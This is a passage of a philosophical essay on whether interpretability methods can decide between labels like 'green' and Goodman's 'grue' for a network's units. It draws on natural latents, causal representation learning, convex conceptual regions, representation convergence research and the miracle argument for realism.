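$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

The left equation is the mediation condition, which means that once we know Λ, learning one part gives no more information about the other. The right equation is the redundancy condition, which means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. *H*(Λ | *X*<sub>1</sub>) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing *X*<sub>1</sub>. Real cases usually meet these conditions only approximately.

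Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Someone takes out a coin, flips it five times, and then flips it five times more. The kind of coin satisfies mediation exactly, because if we know the kind, the first five flips are no help in predicting the next five. It nearly satisfies redundancy, because five flips usually reveal the kind:

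| Heads in five flips | How often this happens | Uncertainty left about the kind of coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 59% | 0.0003 bits |
| 1 or 4 | 33% | 0.015 bits |
| 2 or 3 | 8% | 0.47 bits |

The average is 0.04 bits, down from 1 bit before any flips. Other latents do worse. "The kind of coin and the result of the first flip" satisfies mediation but not redundancy, since one cannot tell from the second batch how the first flip landed. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains, using a biased die, that a natural latent is both the smallest summary of one batch that keeps everything relevant to the other and the largest piece of information that one can calculate from each batch separately.

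The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Suppose that Λ satisfies mediation and that we can calculate Λ′ from either batch. Given Λ, the batches are independent, so the value of Λ′ from the first batch is independent of its value from the second. But the two values are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. Once we know Λ, we therefore know Λ′ too. If the conditions hold only to within small errors,

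$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

For the coins, the right-hand side is about 0.09 bits. So if Bob explains the flips with any latent that makes the batches independent, someone who knows the latent's value will have at most 0.09 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin.

So if Alice uses a natural latent, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's latent, as long as his satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that only a natural latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could use either batch as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of each batch, which is the redundancy condition.

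In their own example, the coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and each batch has 1,000 flips. Λ′ is whether heads or tails came up more often. The two batches nearly always agree about this unless the bias is close to a half, so the redundancy error is only 0.058 bits.

### Does this exclude grue?

Suppose half the blueberries in a set of photographs are green and half are blue, and half the berries of each colour were first examined before 2030. The left and right halves of each photograph have nothing in common except the berry's colour, and neither shows a date. Colour is then a natural latent. Grue fails redundancy, because a green left half leaves us completely uncertain whether the berry is grue.

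This result doesn't assume that green is natural, and it also helps rule out labels tailored to whatever a unit does. Suppose the blueberry classifier sees only the left half of each photograph. That half is occasionally in deep shadow, and the hidden unit is then inactive even on green berries. "Green with the left half out of shadow" fits the activations perfectly but fails redundancy, because the right half doesn't show whether the left is in shadow. If a unit stands for the natural latent that it best tracks, this one stands for green, and its inactivity on shaded green berries is an error. Choosing the label with the fewest errors could not give that answer, because the tailored label has none. But the answer depends on the shadow covering only one half. A yellow lamp that lit the whole photograph would make "looks green to the camera" a better candidate than "green".

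Now suppose a date is printed on both halves. The halves then share both colour and date, so the natural latent is the pair "colour and date". But given the date, a berry's colour and its grueness can each be worked out from the other, so the pair "grueness and date" carries the same information. The theorem fixes a natural latent only up to a change of this kind, which is the change from English to Goodman's language.

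We could treat the date as a separate part of the photograph and look for what the halves have in common apart from it. The answer depends on what we count as the parts:

| Parts | Natural latent of the first two parts |
|---|---|
| Colour of left half, colour of right half, date | green or blue |
| Grueness of left half, grueness of right half, date | grue or bleen |

Both rows contain the same information in total. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, a blog post that applies natural latents to word meaning, acknowledges that dividing the observations into different parts can change the natural latents, although describing a part differently does not. It therefore assumes that different learners come to share a notion of which things are near each other in space and time, and divides the observations accordingly. This favours the first row, because the colour of the left half is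 a fact about one place at one time, while its grueness also depends on when someone first examined the berry, perhaps years earlier.

On this assumption, the theory excludes grue. The assumption is still a preference for some ways of dividing up the world, but it is far weaker than Lewis's ranking of all properties, and physics gives independent reasons for taking nearness in space and time seriously. A sceptic could also reinterpret "near", but Lewis answered this "just more theory" move.

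The same post argues that people must start with a short list of candidate meanings. Suppose a child's view of a scene contains a million bits, and a word could mean any yes-or-no property of that view. Picking out one property would take 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> bits of evidence, yet children often learn a word from a few examples. Most grue-like meanings must therefore be excluded before the child hears the word.

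The post also tests the idea on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. A standard program sorted the flowers into clusters twice, from different starting points. The cluster labels carried about 1.57 bits, and knowing a flower's label from one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label from the other. But both runs used the same four measurements, so the parts were the same from the start.

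Alice and Bob also have to agree in their predictions, and even a small disagreement can give them very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated to it, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits by a standard measure, but Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty. The post offers a way of constructing latents that avoids the worst of this problem, though its bound weakens as the number of parts grows. One commenter doubted that the example is realistic, since learners with similar training would not usually disagree in this way.

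### Recovering hidden causes

Causal representation learning is the study of when a learner can recover hidden causes from observations. Researchers usually assume that latent variables *c*, which people could understand, produce the observations *x* by an unknown process *g*, so that *x* = *g*(*c*). The variables are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

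Recovery is impossible without further assumptions. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues trace this to the kind of reversible mixing that turned two hidden units into a sum and a difference. One coordinate for speech and another for music could become two mixtures of speech and music, and the network could still reconstruct its inputs equally well.

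Most theorems in the field therefore rely on additional structure, which may come from interventions that change the latent variables, natural variation between times or settings, or assumptions such as independence. For instance, in *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study hidden processes that fluctuate randomly in continuous time, and use shifts in how strongly they fluctuate as this structure.

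Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and colleagues use as their main example, learn from pairs of inputs that differ in a few unknown concepts. The method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to reordering and rescaling. But it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

A similar preference for sparse changes can sometimes separate green from grue. Suppose a classifier receives dates as well as colours, and we describe each pair of inputs in two ways:

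| Pair of inputs | Changes in "green" and "early" | Changes in "grue" and "early" |
|---|---|---|
| Green in 2027, blue in 2027 | 1 | 1 |
| Green in 2027, green in 2031 | 1 | 2 |
| Green in 2027, blue in 2031 | 2 | 1 |

Which description is sparser depends on which properties vary separately in the data. "Green" and "early" give the sparser description if the data contain only pairs like those in the first two rows, while "grue" and "early" give it if the data contain only pairs like those in the first and third rows.

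As with the repainted patch earlier, one can defend the first kind of data by treating repainting a berry and waiting four years as separate actions. Someone with Goodman's vocabulary could instead treat the combination as the basic action. As with natural latents, nearness in space and time could justify our choice, because repainting changes the berry's surface at one place and time, whereas the combined action has two stages years apart.

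Joshi and colleagues suggest treating the assumed process as a mathematical statement of what makes a feature interesting. They do not claim that the recovered variables are the true constituents of the world. The features have the properties assumed of the causes, such as varying independently or responding to interventions. This approach makes a preference for some features over others explicit and open to inspection, but does not derive that preference from the data.

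They also offer a structuralist reading, in which we know a pattern of relations and the latent variables are only convenient coordinates for describing it. Whether two patterns count as the same depends on which interactions are available. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, but they respond differently to a magnet. Two representations that behave identically under every available interaction are equivalent for the interpreter's purposes.

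Unlike in the magnet case, no interaction with the blueberry classifier distinguishes "the unit stands for green" from "the unit stands for grue". On the structuralist reading, there may be no real difference between them. That position is consistent, but anyone who holds it has to give up asking whether the unit was wrong about a green patch first examined in 2031.

How much an interpreter needs to recover also depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, sorting inputs into two classes requires recovering the variables only up to an affine transformation, because classes that can be separated by a linear boundary remain so after the transformation. Steering a model may require only the right group of dimensions, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual variable. Developers who monitor for deception in new situations probably need something close to the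 individual variable, along with evidence that deception varied separately in the data from the properties that usually accompany it.

### Regions without gaps

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric test for natural properties. In his theory of conceptual spaces, each point represents a way a thing could be in certain respects, and nearby points represent similar things. A natural property is a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. For example, if two shades count as green, the shades between them should too.

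We can draw a space with a colour axis *h*, running from −1 for blue to 1 for green, and a date axis *s*, which is the number of years before 1 January 2030. Grue is then the region where *h* and *s* are both positive or both negative. A slightly green thing first examined three years early and a blue thing first examined a year late are both grue. The point halfway between them is

$$\left(\frac{0.2 + (-1)}{2},\; \frac{3 + (-1)}{2}\right) = (-0.4,\; 1)$$

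This is a bluish thing first examined a year too early to be grue. The region for grue therefore isn't convex, but the region for green is, because it contains everything with a positive *h*.

Grue becomes convex if we change the space. Let *u* equal *h* for early things and −*h* for late ones. In a space with axes *u* and *s*, grue is the region where *u* is positive, which is convex. Green is now the region where *u* and *s* have the same sign, which is the shape grue had in the original space. Both spaces represent every combination of colour and date, and we cannot use convexity to choose between them.

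A defender of conceptual spaces can say that human similarity judgements determine the axes. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, linked the grue puzzle to people's innate flair for natural kinds. That flair would favour the first space, but the test would then rely on a human sense of similarity without explaining why we should trust it.

A trained network represents its inputs as points in a space of its own. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Lenka Tětková and colleagues measured how nearly convex the regions for different classes are in such spaces. One test takes two examples of a class and measures how much of the line between them the network assigns to that class. Another follows a path through neighbouring examples, which suits data that lie on a curved surface. They found approximately convex regions in networks for images, text, audio, human movement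 and medical scans, and further training on a task generally made the regions more convex.

These findings show that networks organise many human categories compactly, without anyone choosing the axes by hand. But a linear probe divides an activation space with a flat boundary, and the region on each side is convex. The XORs that Marks could read from LLaMA-2-13B with linear probes therefore also passed the convexity test, and a network that represented colours and dates in the same way would have a convex region for grue. Convexity helps even less with the blueberry classifier's single unit, because its active range is convex whether we call it "green" or "grue".

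### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

If very different networks came to represent the world in the same way, we might infer that they had found structure that was already there. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argued that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one is trained on images and another on text, and that these representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The unsupervised translation between text-embedding models described earlier is consistent with this hypothesis.

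One common measure of similarity takes the same *n* inputs in two networks and asks how many of each input's *k* nearest neighbours in one network are also among its *k* nearest in the other. Other measures are global and compare the whole pattern of relations among the inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such scores can rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. For unrelated representations, the expected overlap between neighbours is

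$$\frac{k}{n - 1}$$

which is 1 per cent for 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, however wide the networks are. For global measures, the corresponding baseline grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. A wider network can therefore look more similar to another simply because it is wider.

Depth causes a separate problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that its representation of one input was paired with the other network's representation of a different one. They repeated this many times, running the same search for the best layers each time, to find out what score chance would produce.

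After this correction, the growth in global similarity largely disappeared, but different networks still tended to place the same inputs close together, even across images and text. The distances between these neighbours were less consistent. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting the best score over all layers can cause the loss of global convergence, which would leave open whether representations converge globally. They also answer critics who found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger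 sets of inputs. With more inputs, the same number of neighbours covers a shorter distance, which makes the test more demanding and explains at least part of the collapse.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for some kind of convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. The convergence may be due to something other than the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that versions with random weights were more similar to one another than trained versions were. It attributes much of the convergence to shared architecture, and the similarity that remains after training to both shared architecture and shared statistics of language. The trained models' similarity was concentrated in the stages that process the input,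 and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

Two random networks given the same sentences can preserve some of the same similarities among them, so the correct pairing will score higher than a shuffled one even though neither network has learned anything. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling correction therefore shows that two representations are related, but a comparison with random networks is needed to show that learning produced the relation.

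Image and text models differ in both the form of their inputs and their training, so agreement between them is better evidence that the world influences which features they learn. But people chose what to photograph and write about according to their interests. If both kinds of model group berries by ripeness, the reason might be that ripeness is a fundamental property of berries, or that people photograph and describe berries mostly when they want to eat them. Comparing systems that also differed in their senses and tasks would be more informative, for example by including one that detected the ultraviolet light birds can see.

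*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that different embeddings share structure but sees no good reason to infer a Platonic reality from this. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that, without a criterion for what determines a representation's content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for representation. It recommends studying how a system uses a representation in a task.

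That objection also applies to labels. Suppose a hundred networks with different designs all developed a unit that was active on green patches and inactive on blue ones. This would be good evidence that the grouping is useful and that the unit is not an accident of one training run. But if all the training took place before 2030, the hundred networks would give no more reason than one network does to label the unit "green" rather than "grue".

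### Would success be a miracle?

Successful generalisation might show that a network's representations match something real, even though agreement cannot. According to a well-known argument for scientific realism, associated with Putnam, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. By the same reasoning, the success of networks on new inputs would be a miracle if their representations matched nothing real.

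Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain generalisation by the structure of the world. Structure here means that one can describe the world's behaviour more briefly than by listing every observation. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements. Training data inherit this structure, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns the structure. Networks trained on randomised data may memorise their examples but do not generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a successful network contains something for interpreters to discover, and that an explanation should match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs.

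Bas van Fraassen replied to the original miracle argument that scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the surviving ones work. Training similarly discards weights that do badly. This selection explains why a network does well on its training examples, but not why it also does well on examples that played no part in it. The miracle argument is strongest for these new examples, and it gives good reason to believe that a network that works in new conditions has learned a pattern that still holds in them.

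It is harder to say what the pattern is. Image classifiers find predictive patterns that people cannot see. Unless those patterns are artefacts, the miracle argument supports their reality as strongly as it supports the reality of green. A network's success therefore doesn't show that it has *our* concepts. Joshi and colleagues mention van Fraassen's alternative of accepting a theory because it fits what we observe, without believing its claims about what we can't observe. On that view, an interpreter can use a feature for prediction and control without claiming that it is one of the model's real concepts.

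The argument has some force against "grue" once the date has passed. If the blueberry classifier sorts berries correctly in 2031, we can explain its success by saying that its unit represents green, that green berries are unripe, and that the output follows from both. On the "grue" reading, the unit misrepresents every patch. For the classifier to still get every answer right, a later step would have to cancel out the errors, as in the deviant reading of the Othello model, and this makes the success look like a coincidence.

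Before 2030, the unit would be right about every patch whether we read it as detecting green or grue, so either reading would explain its record. To predict that the classifier will keep working, we have to expect green berries first examined in 2031 to be unripe like the earlier ones. This is the kind of induction that Goodman's riddle concerns. Our knowledge of pigments supports the expectation, since colour depends on pigments and the date of examination does not affect them. But that knowledge rests on earlier inductions, each with its own grue-like rival.
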